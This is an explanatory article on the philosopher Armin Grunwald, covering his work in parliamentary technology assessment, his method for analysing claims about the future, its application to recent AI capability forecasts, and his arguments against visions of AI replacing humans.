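# Armin Grunwald on the singularity, AI risk and technology assessment

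## Who Armin Grunwald is and what technology assessment does

Armin Grunwald is a German physicist and philosopher who advises his country's parliament on technology. Since October 1999 he has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, the largest institute of its kind in Germany. Since 2002 he has also headed the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which ITAS runs for the parliament. His field, technology assessment (TA), examines the possible consequences of a technology in order to inform parliaments, the public and engineers. He has also written a good deal about artificial intelligence, particularly against the idea of a singularity, a supposed point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding and control. Drawing on the habits of his profession, he argues that stories about such a future are better evidence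 of how people now see themselves and their machines than of what is coming.

### An unplanned career

*Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026) is a long written interview in which Giovanni Frigo, an ethicist at ITAS, asks Grunwald about his career. Grunwald took his doctorate in theoretical solid-state physics at Cologne in 1987 (the date is from *Armin Grunwald*, the Balsillie School's short profile of him as a fellow). At the time he had no interest in innovation and kept his distance even from experimental physics. He then went into the software industry because he needed to earn money, and he remembers the change as a shock. His work there included luggage handling for a new airport.

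He began to study philosophy as a counterweight. His frame of reference became Critical Theory, above all *Dialectic of Enlightenment* by Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who argued that reason, which was supposed to free people, can become a new means of dominating them. He suspects that living in both worlds at once taught him to see technology as ambivalent, since the same device often brings both benefit and damage.

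In 1990 Grunwald read in his local newspaper that the Bundestag was getting an office of technology assessment. He was 30 and had never heard the term. His first job in the field was at the German Aerospace Center. When the US Congress closed its own assessment office in 1995, he gave up on the field and left it for a few months, until the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann brought him back as his deputy at the new European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, an institute for technology assessment and the ethics of science. He went on to ITAS and TAB, and in 2007 he took the chair of philosophy and ethics of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He is due to retire in 2027.

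### Damage from technology that works

Technology assessment began with politicians in the US Congress, where the term came up in the mid-1960s. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, the first institution of its kind. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, gives two reasons. One was a growing awareness that technical progress also did harm. The other was that Congress was losing power relative to the president and the departments, which had money, staff and full access to scientists. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats set the office's agenda. Republicans closed the office in 1995, after winning both houses, but by then Denmark, Britain, the Netherlands, France and Germany had parliamentary offices of their own.

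These offices deal mostly with harm from technology that works as intended, rather than from accidents. Here Grunwald draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in German in 1979. Grunwald reads him as arguing that the major ethical problems of modern technology come from machines and substances that do their job smoothly. The textbook case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry released for decades before anyone saw the hole in the ozone layer. Climate change is a larger case, caused by combustion engines, coal plants and industrial meat production working as designed. Such unintended consequences build up slowly, result from the actions of a great many people and are sometimes irreversible. Grunwald concludes that trial and error is no longer a responsible way to introduce powerful technology.

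He also doubts that engineers can eliminate the problem during design. He tells Frigo that building good values into a product is better than not doing so, but people will use the product in ways its designers never imagined, so somebody has to keep monitoring its use after release.

The CFC case can also be used against the ethics of technology. The sociologist Gotthard Bechmann argued that if the consequences of a technology are unpredictable, ethicists have nothing to reflect on. Grunwald dismisses this as a sham argument in *Technology assessment*, a chapter in a 2025 collection on the German history of the field. He replies that the purposes of a technology are known from the start and people can argue about them. He adds that whoever acts without knowing the consequences is taking a risk, often on behalf of others, and this calls for more moral justification. This seems right as a defence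 of ethics. It does not show that an assessor could have foreseen the ozone hole before the evidence came in, but Grunwald does not claim this. He promises early recognition and early warning.

Assessors now work in three settings. As policy advisers, they deal with matters a parliament can decide, such as safety standards or research funding. In public dialogue, they bring citizens and interest groups into debates about a technology, often before its design is settled. In engineering, they join the development work, for example by estimating a product's environmental burden from raw material to disposal. The methods overlap, and Grunwald offers the scheme as a practical aid, not a strict classification. He gives the work the same aim in all three settings. He calls it enhancing reflexivity, which means helping people consider more consequences, and more of the values at stake, before they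 decide.

### What ethics lacks and what assessment lacks

In Germany in the 1990s, philosophers working on the ethics of technology and scholars of technology assessment both offered to guide technology policy. The assessors relied mainly on sociology and economics. Each group often denied that the other was competent to give such guidance. In *Technology Assessment or Ethics of Technology?*, Grunwald (1999) reviewed the dispute and found both groups partly right.

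Ethics on its own has what Grunwald called an operational deficit. Ethicists don't know enough about how technology develops or how ministries and parliaments decide, so their advice tends to be too general to act on. Technology assessment on its own has a normative deficit, because assessors know the world of technology well but cannot justify a direction. According to the 2025 chapter, anyone who wants to steer technology needs to know the situation, which means produce which effects, and where to go. Social science can supply the first two. For the third, it can at best show what people currently accept, and a technology is not acceptable just because most people accept it.

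Assessors also could not avoid value judgments by sticking to description. In the passages of the 1999 article that Grunwald and Frigo reprint, Grunwald notes that TAB's statutes forbid it to make prescriptive recommendations, but adds that the choice of terms already brings values into the description. He also limits the role of ethics, saying that a cost-benefit analysis may be enough where a decision raises no moral conflict.

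A harder objection came from followers of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who said that modern society has no centre. Science, business, law and politics each follow their own rules, they argued, so there is nobody to whom an ethics of responsible technology could be addressed. Grunwald accepts the description but rejects the conclusion. He argues that ethical reflection needs no central addressee, because it can take place inside a planning procedure, a company or a regulatory agency, wherever people face a conflict. But this works only where the participants want to reflect. He concedes that no argument can persuade those who would rather let events take their course.

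These disputes led to a positive programme, "rational TA", which Gethmann and Grunwald developed at the European Academy in the late 1990s. Its central conviction was that people can argue about norms with reasons and need not leave them to bargaining. Grunwald borrows three tests from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher: whether the factual claims are sound, whether the means suit the ends, and whether the ends themselves are justifiable. Unintended consequences complicate the last test. An AI system may serve a defensible purpose but have effects that conflict with ethical principles once it is widely used, so the assessor has to judge those effects too.

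The word "rational" meant something more modest than it sounds. On this view, any deliberation starts from something the participants already agree on, and its results hold only for those participants and under those conditions. Grunwald stopped using the label more than ten years ago because it sounded technocratic and implied that everybody else was irrational. He now thinks the approach also underestimated how thoroughly knowledge, values, hopes and fears mix when people talk about the future. That is why he turned to the study of technology futures, meaning statements made today about a future with some technology. His view of citizen participation has also changed. The Gethmann camp more or less rejected it. Grunwald says he never shared the strict version of that view, though he published a paper on participation in 2004 with "a sceptical analysis" in its title. By 2019 he counted inclusion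 as one of the three defining features of technology assessment, along with anticipation and the management of complexity.

Much of this thinking went into books for students and practitioners. The German introduction *Technikfolgenabschätzung* came out in 2002 and reached its third edition in 2022, according to his own list, *Publications* (Grunwald, 2024). A fourth edition followed in 2025. The fullest statement in English is *Technology Assessment in Practice and Theory* (2019). Grunwald edited the *Handbuch Technikethik*, on the ethics of technology, in 2013, and its second edition with Rafaela Hillerbrand in 2022. He also co-edited a German handbook of technology assessment in 2021 and edited the English *Handbook of Technology Assessment* in 2024. *Der unterlegene Mensch*, on humanity in the face of algorithms and robots, is separate from these books.

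### Honest brokers in parliament

Even if assessors cannot avoid values, Grunwald wants them to be honest brokers, a term he takes from the American political scientist Roger Pielke. An honest broker sets out alternative options and their consequences without telling politicians which to choose. Grunwald's reason is that judging which future is worth having depends on ideas of a good life and a just society, and scientists have no democratic mandate to settle those for everyone else.

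For Grunwald, a good finding is a chain of if-then statements, such as "if you build this and regulate it that way, then expect these costs, risks and conflicts." The assessor is responsible for the link between the "if" and the "then", while citizens and their representatives decide whether to make the "if" come true. He likes to compare assessors to mapmakers, who can describe the roads but do not decide where to go. He therefore rejects two narrower roles, the Cassandra who only warns (a role he associates with Jonas's "heuristics of fear") and the scout who only looks for opportunities.

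Grunwald thinks an adviser can have influence without ever recommending anything. Politicians and companies often claim that there is no alternative, and an adviser who presents a workable one shows that the claim was a preference or an interest. A new option also changes how the existing ones look. And since the assessor attaches arguments to each option, based on criteria such as sustainability, the options do not come out equal. This last step stretches the idea of neutrality, because someone has to choose the criteria. Grunwald's safeguard is to disclose them so that others can challenge them.

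TAB's procedure for choosing topics follows this division of labour. About every 18 months, all committees and parliamentary groups may propose topics. Grunwald reports that recent rounds brought 40 to 50 requests for about 12 projects. TAB comments on what is feasible and drafts a list, and the politicians then choose by consensus. If they voted by majority, the governing parties, which hold the majority in the committees, could block the opposition's questions. Consensus also gives each group something close to a veto.

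Once the topic is settled, the scientists take over. TAB commissions outside experts, weighs their reports and writes up the options. Its head and staff take no instructions on this work from the Bundestag or from their employer, according to TAB's *About us*. The Bundestag (2025) explains in its handbook that it put the office outside its own administration partly to lower the risk of party influence. Politicians return at the end, when the committee approves the report. According to Grunwald, approval certifies only that TAB has done what it was commissioned to do, and the political argument about the content starts afterwards. But approval also requires consensus, so science and politics are less clearly separated at the end of a project than in the middle.

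TAB's reports sometimes influence policy directly. After its study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called in 2003 for research into the health risks of nanomaterials. A study of a long blackout, which predicted numerous deaths within days, led to a review of civil protection. Most of the more than 200 reports, on subjects from space travel to ChatGPT in schools, have had a less direct effect by helping parties form a position. Grunwald acknowledges that the public rarely notices the reports, and that 60 to 80 percent of committee members are new after each election and usually do not know the office exists. The case for the model comes largely from Grunwald, who runs the office, but the Bundestag has kept renewing the contract, most recently in 2023, by a unanimous vote, until August 2028.

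### The charge of technocracy

The oldest criticism of the field is that it hands political questions to experts. The sociologist Brian Wynne made it in 1975, when the US office was three years old, and scholars who study science from the outside have repeated it since. They point out that assessors depend on funding from the institutions they advise and so belong to the system they ought to question.

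Grunwald again appeals to the idea of the honest broker. A technocrat looks for the one best solution, whereas an assessor multiplies options, so technology assessment can even be subversive. He adds that the field has learned to examine its own position and guard its independence. This is a good answer to the accusation that experts decide in place of politicians, but a weaker one to the suspicion that some options are never considered. In Grunwald and Frigo, he admits that being part of the system makes it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to criticise the system's basic convictions. Assessors who questioned economic growth, for example, might provoke resistance, lose funds and, out of fear of that, start to censor themselves. He considers such dangers serious but manageable. ITAS has basic funding that leaves it considerable freedom to choose its own subjects, while TAB depends on topics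 that all the parliamentary groups can agree on.

Grunwald thinks the broker cannot be neutral about everything, and that assessors have to take democracy's side when democracy itself comes under attack. He imagines a dictator who commissions a careful study of surveillance technology, including its side effects, to make sure that opponents cannot hack it. Even if the methods were impeccable, Grunwald would refuse to call the study technology assessment, because the people affected have no say and nobody has justified the purpose.

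All of this rests on a premise that he states openly, that arguments must be able to make a difference in politics. He knows that some call this over-idealistic. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, whom he cites, is among those who accuse believers in deliberation of overlooking power, and he himself describes technology assessment as a pawn in conflicts of interest, with lobby groups to deal with and a precarious existence in parliament. He answers that arguments do count again and again, even if not always, and that where they do not, the ideal still serves as a measure of what has gone wrong. The second claim would hold however often arguments failed, so it is rather weak evidence for the premise. The first can be tested, and the record is mixed. The blackout study changed policy, but two decades of careful reports did not save the office in Washington. Grunwald writes that the rise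 of populist parties has so far not harmed TAB, though it has harmed some of its European counterparts, and he calls parliamentary assessment fragile in principle.

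## How Grunwald judges claims about the future

Technology assessors describe what to expect if a technology is built, but as Grunwald says in the interview in Grunwald and Frigo, "we don't have any data from the future." Assessors therefore use models and theories from other disciplines, and much of Grunwald's own theoretical work is about how to judge the results.

Grunwald calls statements of this kind "technology futures". His examples in *Technikzukünfte als Forschungsgegenstand der Geistes- und Sozialwissenschaften* include market forecasts, climate and energy scenarios, the visions of scientists and research managers, science-fiction films and a region's plans for its own development. All of them describe a society living with some technology, not the technology alone. The plural "futures" is as odd in German as it is in English, but he uses it deliberately, because people make futures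 rather than discover them, and those who know and want different things make different ones.

Grunwald argues that because nobody can observe the future, statements about it can draw only on what people know, assume, value and want today. When a decision is due, nobody can yet check such a statement against events. But people can check whether the knowledge behind it is sound, whether its assumptions are plausible and openly stated, and whether its conclusion follows.

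Grunwald adds that a forecast about society can change the society it describes. A prediction may come true or fail because someone made it, so a forecaster, unlike an astronomer, is never only an observer.

The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion needs a qualification. A forecast can be checked once its date has passed. If someone's last twenty forecasts came true, others have a reason to trust her next one, even if they cannot follow how she arrived at it. Grunwald could accept this, since a track record is itself present knowledge, but track records play little part in his account.

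### Taking a forecast apart

Grunwald separates a claim about the future into components of different quality. The best is knowledge that meets the usual scientific standards. The next best are estimates of later developments, such as the age structure of a population in 2050, that present knowledge supports but does not prove. Conditions of continuity, which assume that business goes on as usual and nothing disruptive happens, rank third. The weakest are ad hoc assumptions. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* quotes him describing these as "set" and not grounded in knowledge.

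In a forecast of electricity demand, today's consumption and the efficiency of motors are knowledge, while population growth is an extrapolation. The forecast also assumes continuity, such as the absence of a major war, and its carbon price for 2045 may be a number that somebody simply entered. Value judgments affect all of it, because someone decided that the model should cover costs but not, say, the look of the landscape. Once the parts are separate, critics can examine each one and compare the whole with rival forecasts.

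This is also why Grunwald doesn't expect larger databases and faster computers to resolve disagreements about the future. Better data can settle a dispute about consumption but not one about what matters, because a person can reject a value judgment without making a factual mistake. He concludes that a pluralistic society will keep producing different futures, though how much they differ depends on the field.

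### Prediction, scenarios and interpretation

In 2014 Grunwald distinguished three kinds of guidance that studies of the future can give, depending on how far the available futures agree.

Where reliable causal knowledge makes claims about the future converge, they can serve as predictions. Decision-makers like predictions best because they hope to derive the future from present knowledge, and then the optimal decision from that future. Grunwald thinks this hope is usually futile and also confused, because it treats part of the future as fixed and part as open to choice, and the people who hold it seldom say which part is which. If both derivations worked, an algorithm could make the decision and there would be nothing left to debate. He compares prediction to weather forecasts, which are most reliable in settled weather, when people need them least.

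When scenarios of the future differ but good arguments rule out the extremes, Grunwald says they form a corridor. His example is older scenarios of energy demand in 2050, which differed by factors of two to four. That was far too much for an optimal plan, but the scenarios were not arbitrary. In such cases, planners can look for robust strategies that do well in every scenario inside the corridor. Grunwald regards the variety as an advantage because it reminds everyone that the outcome is still open.

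Sometimes there is no corridor, because visions run from paradise to apocalypse and nobody has the knowledge to rank them. No strategy follows from contradictory premises, and in practice each party picks the future that justifies what it already wanted. Here Grunwald proposes hermeneutic analysis, which means interpreting statements about the future to learn about the present. The analyst asks why people combine particular fragments of knowledge with particular hopes and fears, and why they do so now. Grunwald admits that this gives much less than a prediction would. It only improves the debate in which people decide.

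He also concedes that convergence and divergence are the ends of a continuum, and that someone still has to work out a procedure for placing a given case on it. This is a serious gap, because his wording leaves open whether a corridor exists only where everybody accepts its edges or wherever good arguments exclude the outliers. On the first reading, a stubborn minority could dissolve any corridor by disputing it loudly enough. The second reading fits Grunwald's general trust in reasons better, and it is the only one safe to use, because it requires the minority to produce better arguments.

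### Salvation and doom at the nanoscale

Grunwald developed the method largely through work on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Understanding Nanotechnology*, a chapter of his 2016 book on responsible innovation, says that the public hardly worried about it in the 1990s, when "nano" was almost a synonym for good science. But the engineer Eric Drexler had already imagined tiny robots that would build copies of themselves atom by atom. Ball points out in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that sugar, wood or humans could supply the carbon-rich material these robots would need.

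In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy turned this into a widely read warning about technologies that could make humanity superfluous. Two years later Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited an American report that predicted that the convergence of nanotechnology with biology, computing and brain research would improve human performance. People thus expected both salvation and doom from the same field, though almost nobody could say what products would come of it.

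Ethicists were at first slow to take an interest in nanotechnology. In *Explorative nanophilosophy applied ethics*, Grunwald cites Alfred Nordmann and Arie Rip's later complaint that nanoethics had become too futuristic, paying too much attention to devices that read thoughts and too little to developments already under way.

Nordmann (2007), a philosopher in Darmstadt, had made the case at length in *If and Then*. He describes sentences that begin with a possibility ("if we could stop ageing") and end with a duty ("then whoever opposes the research is letting people die"). By the end, the "if" has been dropped, and an imagined future is treated as creating obligations now. He calls this speculative ethics, meaning moral debate that treats technologies that may never exist as if they were on their way. He objects that it rests on credulity and wastes ethical attention, which is scarce. He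 also thinks it is partly unintelligible, because nobody has a standpoint from which to judge a humanity improved beyond recognition.

One of Grunwald's examples is a workshop on links between brains and computers. Immobilised patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. According to the draft minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that progress in spelling by concentration could not be extrapolated to communicating thoughts. Both sides turned out partly right. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded a patient's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, less than half of conversational speed, using an implant that picked up attempted mouth movements rather than thoughts.

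Another of Nordmann's examples has aged worse. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to the creationist's trick of treating a lack of proof as if it made both sides equally credible. He was right that uncertainty alone does not make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom's judgment about which futures deserved attention now looks much better than Nordmann's.

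Nordmann objected to only some talk of the future. He gave global warming as a counterexample, because people first examined the "if" by asking whether the trend was real and would continue, and they could answer without assuming imaginary breakthroughs.

### Vision assessment

Citing Grunwald, Nordmann wanted ethics to start from what he called vision assessment. Grunwald had presented it in 2004 as an additional tool for analysing technology futures. Its three steps overlap in practice.

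The assessor first analyses what the vision claims as fact, where knowledge is missing, what picture of a good life it contains, who spreads it and what they hope to gain. The assessor then evaluates how well present knowledge supports the claims, whether the values stand up to argument, and how the vision compares with its rivals. Nordmann's distinction between physical and technical possibility applies here to self-copying robots, since a machine that breaks no law of nature may still be one that nobody can build. In the last step, which Grunwald calls vision management, the assessor takes the results back to researchers, funders and citizens, with alternatives where one vision has crowded out the others, so that they can decide how to deal with the vision now.

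In 2010 Grunwald gave qualified support to spending time on remote possibilities. He agreed that nobody can do applied ethics on a device whose consequences are unknown. But he argued that visions of a technology influence how the public sees it, what governments fund and which users engineers have in mind, whether or not the technology ever arrives. He therefore thought someone should examine these visions, provided that the examiner first makes clear how little anyone knows. He proposed calling this work explorative philosophy. Its purpose is to clarify concepts, such as where healing ends and enhancement begins, before a decision depends on them. Nordmann also accepted far-fetched scenarios as thought experiments, as long as nobody mistook them for foresight, so the two men differ more over what to call this work than over what philosophers should do.

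Grunwald later applied the idea to responsible research and innovation, a largely European programme for opening research to public scrutiny from the start. The programme faces Bechmann's problem of unpredictable consequences, and Grunwald responds in *The Hermeneutic Side of Responsible Research and Innovation* with a "hermeneutical turn". This extends responsibility to the stories told about a technology, since whoever presents a laboratory technique as a revolution, or as a threat to the species, is acting now and can answer for it now. The book's opening chapter, *What Makes New Science and Technology Meaningful to Society?*, adds that scientists and engineers need to involve the public in giving a technology its meaning.

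Grunwald still works on such stories. The July newsletter from ITAS (2026) lists his new article with Grossarth on narratives of technology as tragedy.

### When a small chance is enough

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008, arguing that a ban on far-fetched scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, whether the issue is current or remote.

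Part of her case is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of a million deaths. If a cheap precaution would halve that chance, it would be strange to refuse it because the event will probably never happen. A rule that counts only "credible" threats can therefore be less cautious than cost-benefit analysis, even though its supporters call themselves precautionary. In *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, Michelfelder (2011) defends speculation, mainly about computing, on other grounds. She argues that it can draw attention to values that would otherwise be ignored, reframe issues and let people raise questions that nobody would have voiced.

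The weak point in the arithmetic is the one-in-a-thousand probability. If that figure is an ad hoc assumption, so is the expected toll, however exact it looks. Sven Ove Hansson, whom Grunwald cites, has examined arguments from mere possibility. These arguments are unreliable because they can support opposite conclusions. A new technology might wipe out humanity, but it might also prevent a plague that would have done so.

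But refusing to examine a scenario because its probability is unknown in effect sets that probability at zero, which is unjustified. Roache seems right that remoteness is the wrong test. A better test is whether the scenario has some support beyond being possible, such as a known mechanism or a measured trend. Grunwald's method of breaking forecasts into their parts is more useful for this than Nordmann's warnings about wasted attention.

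### From 27 hours to superintelligence

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a task and then checks whether a model can do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. Some people conclude from this trend that superintelligence, an AI that exceeds humans in practically every intellectual task, is close. How far do the data support that conclusion?

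The 27-hour figure is a measurement, though a rough one, and it applies to tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few harder ones were left to test it on. The doubling time comes from a line fitted to many such measurements, so it depends less on any one of them.

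Extrapolating that pace for another year gives 3.3 more doublings, which would increase the horizon about tenfold, to roughly 270 hours or nearly seven working weeks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from earlier in 2026, put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, and a return to that pace would give only about 80 hours. The post also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

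Everything after that depends on assumptions, the first being that progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks, and warned that it may not be general. METR's November update tested this directly. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on such tasks too, so models are behind on them but may still catch up.

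Another assumption is that AI that can do AI research will set off a self-reinforcing acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this into three links that others can examine separately: better models must supply more research labour, more labour must mean more effective research even if computing power stays fixed, and more research must produce better models. He considers the first link much stronger than he used to. His view of the second has changed only a little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

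The evidence for the acceleration is also hard to inspect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. They forecast AI that makes human researchers dispensable at some point in 2027. But METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it allowed several readings. Grunwald asks that outsiders be able to check how a forecast came about, but they can't check the redacted evidence behind METR's estimate.

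Lifland and colleagues make their date conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is an assumption about what people will choose, and Grunwald wants forecasters to distinguish such open choices from what is fixed.

Value judgments already affect how AI abilities are measured. A 50 percent success rate is a sensible threshold for an early warning but a useless one for running a power station. Testing the skills needed for AI research rather than nursing reflects a view about which abilities matter most. Deciding whether to welcome superintelligence or try to prevent it also requires a value judgment, however long the measured time horizon is.

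With data like these, AI forecasts about software over the next year or so are no longer of the hermeneutic kind. A range from about 80 to 270 hours is a corridor, if a wide one, and the evidence is now against anyone who expects no progress at all. Superintelligence has no agreed corridor, but the dispute has changed since the debates about nanobots, because forecasters now disagree about particular links, and evidence can count for or against each of them. A corridor forms as findings rule out one extreme after another. Davidson, for instance, thinks that the doubling of research speed without a computing bottleneck already rules out the strongest sceptical position held by some economists.

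Hermeneutic analysis can explain why people find the story of an intelligence explosion thrilling or terrible, but it cannot establish whether more research labour speeds up research when computing power is fixed. Grunwald's own method requires someone to ask that question. A parliament that cannot settle it could follow his approach to energy and look for measures that are worth having in every scenario, such as giving independent assessors the right to publish the evidence behind estimates of this effect.

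## His case against the idea that AI will replace humans

Grunwald disputes the idea that machines will take humanity's place more than he disputes that AI will keep improving and overtake people at one task after another. Some people conclude that such progress will lead to replacement, and a few look forward to it.

Grunwald wrote *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("The inferior human", 2019) for general readers. In the preface he describes himself as an optimist, or at least a calm person, but he worries that ethics, regulation and an active public may not keep technology on a humane course. He considers worry useful because it makes people notice a problem and act, whereas fear makes them passive, like a rabbit staring at a snake. In *The inferior human being* (2018), ITAS announced the book as an attempt to turn widespread concern about digitalisation into commitment instead of fatalism.

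This distinction is about how a feeling affects people, so it cannot be used to judge which dangers are real. Grunwald therefore promises to check whether each worry is justified, and he reports with some surprise that the real problems were often not the ones in the news. He credits the philosopher Günther Anders with telling the story of the inferior human some sixty years earlier, when Anders described people as antiquated beside their own machines. Grunwald's last chapter, "The superior human", reverses the book's title. *Der unterlegene Mensch* (2019), a two-page review of the book in ITAS's own journal, TATuP, has a subtitle that means "digitalisation between hope and dread".

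### From better humans to no humans

Grunwald made the fuller argument in a lecture at the Catholic Academy in Munich in July 2019, which the academy's magazine printed as *Digitale Aufrüstung des Gehirns* (2020). He describes two waves of visions. In the first, futurists had talked for about twenty years of enhancing humans with a chip that backs up memory, another on the optic nerve that records everything a person sees, or extra limbs wired to the nervous system. He sees ethical questions in this but nothing religious, since people would still be using technology to get something they want. In the second wave, transhumanists want technology to take humans beyond their biological limits, including death. As Grunwald describes them, they regard enhancement as a duty and today's implants as the start of humanity's gradual abdication.

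In the more recent visions, algorithms and robots surpass humans in everything and make them superfluous, and upgrading humans is no longer the aim. Some enthusiasts see this replacement as humanity's mission. Grunwald calls such thinking techno-eschatology, because it treats technology as the goal of history rather than a means, and as what will save humans from their own weakness.

He illustrates it with three stories that he says the media like to tell. A digital teacher talks to thirty pupils at once, to each about something different, and is endlessly patient and incorruptible in its marking. A digital judge has every file in legal history at hand and is never moody. A political machine, authorised by the Bundestag and following its ethical guidelines, analyses all of society's data and works out the best possible law in seconds. All three stories portray the human professionals as vain,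 tired, biased or corrupt, and the machine as having every virtue one could want in a good teacher or judge. Grunwald admits that people often do fail in these ways, but he thinks the comparison is to blame for making abdication look almost reasonable.

The story about politics has another flaw, which follows from his view of the honest broker. Parliament's guidelines would have to define "best" before the machine started. Citizens disagree about that definition, so either the dispute would remain unresolved or the machine would settle it without a mandate.

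Grunwald also points out religious parallels, such as product launches staged like a liturgy. He is a Christian, and he told Frigo that the history of technology supports the religious conviction that humans cannot create paradise. The parallels may explain why these visions appeal to people who have lost their faith. But a belief can fill a religious gap and still be true, so he needs his other arguments to show that the visions are wrong.

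### Comparing people like cars

Grunwald says the visionaries compare humans and machines by a finite list of performance figures, as children compare cars in the card game Quartett, where the faster or stronger car wins the trick. In such a comparison, people lose to a pocket calculator. He thinks it quite possible that algorithms and robots will one day outperform humans at everything that can be compared this way. Because he makes this large concession, new benchmark results cannot refute his main point, which is that the list leaves out what matters about being human.

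In a later chapter, *Soziale Roboter*, he goes further and argues that even asking whether a human or an algorithm is better presupposes a machine model of the human. That seems too strong, since a hospital can compare two surgeons by their complication rates without treating them as machines. Grunwald makes the point better in the same chapter when he writes that doctors use technical models of the body to great benefit, and that the mistake begins only when someone equates the person with the model. By that standard, it is fine to ask whether a human or an algorithm drives more safely, as long as nobody takes the answer to define what people are.

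In another respect, Grunwald concedes too much in the lecture when he says that the techno-optimists would be right if humans were nothing but machines. Even then, they would be wrong to conclude that people ought to step aside for AI. Nobody thinks a less gifted child has less right to a future than a gifted one, and this judgment doesn't depend on a theory of what children are made of.

So the argument works well against people who say that humans should make way for something better, but it is much weaker against the prediction that humans will be replaced whether or not they should be. An employer can replace a translator with software simply because the software is good and cheap, without holding any view of human nature.

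Two books from 2021 develop the idea of human self-understanding. In his introduction to *Wer bist du, Mensch?* ("Who are you, human?"), Grunwald treats images of humanity, such as the laughing animal, the toolmaker or the maximiser of utility, as models that serve different purposes. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which is true, but that people live by these images and can make them come true. If people collectively understand themselves as digital machines, they become digital machines. He therefore wants many images to exist side by side, and recalls how Stalin's regime enforced its picture of the "new Soviet man".

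If no image of humanity is true or false, Grunwald's objection to the image of humans as machines has to be that it does harm when it drives out other images, not that it is false. This objection is easier to defend than the claim in the lecture, though Grunwald asserts the self-fulfilling effect without measuring it.

The other book, *Living Technology* (2021), is about the blurring line between technology and life. Biologists intervene ever more deeply in organisms from bacteria to humans, while AI makes lifeless devices more autonomous. The Center for Life Ethics in Bonn, announcing a lecture by Grunwald on the subject, notes that bioethics and the ethics of technology developed largely separately because the line used to be clear. The blurring is awkward for Grunwald, who insists on a categorical difference between humans and machines. In *Soziale Roboter* he replies that the difference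 is eroding in everyday speech and behaviour but not in philosophy or law. He adds that philosophy and law may not protect the difference forever, because lawmakers could grant robots rights if everyone came to believe that robots deserved them.

### The spade and the last two centuries

Grunwald argues that every technology does something better than people do, or nobody would need it. Cranes lift more, for example, and trains carry more. He says that claiming the future belongs to digital technology because it is better is like claiming the future belongs to the spade because it digs better holes than a hand.

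Grunwald's argument is right about any single ability. We learn little about the fate of humanity when a chess computer beats the world champion. But a spade needs someone to hold it and decide where to dig, and it frees people to do other work. The visionaries are describing a machine that would also decide where to dig, do the other work and design the next spade. We do not know whether anyone can build such a machine, and the history of tools like the spade does not help to answer that. Grunwald can fairly object when someone simply extrapolates from "better at much" to "better at everything", but he cannot dismiss the extrapolation as trivial, because evidence that machines are mastering a wider range of tasks would support it.

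Grunwald also argues from experience that technical progress has brought unintended harm along with its benefits for at least two hundred years. Anyone who promises paradise therefore has to explain how technology will stop causing such harm, and he finds no hint of an explanation. This is a strong argument against promises of paradise, but a moderate enthusiast could reply that technology only has to make the world better, not perfect. Grunwald himself tells Frigo that he is extremely happy about much of this progress.

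The argument also has little to do with replacement, because an ambivalent technology can still replace people as one of its unintended consequences.

### Who writes the code

According to technological determinism, technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Grunwald says that many people talk about digitalisation this way, as if it were a speeding train that nobody could stop or steer. He replied in 2019 that humans make all of it and that no mysterious force drives progress. Humans write every line of code, build the hardware and invent the business models. They have values and interests, and they do this work for companies, institutions and secret services.

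The claim about code no longer holds. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ported about 535,000 lines of the software project Bun to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Even in 2019 the claim was incomplete as a description of machine learning. Engineers write the program that trains a neural network, but nobody writes the millions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the system behaves. Grunwald was more careful in *Der unterlegene Mensch*, where he wrote that digital technology cannot produce itself, "at least not yet".

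Most of Grunwald's point about interests still holds, whether a person or an AI writes the code. Someone wanted Bun rewritten in a different language, chose the model and put an engineer in charge. Companies decide which models to train and sell. In Grunwald and Frigo, he calls determinism the ideology of the powerful, because people who blame "the AI" forget the firms behind it.

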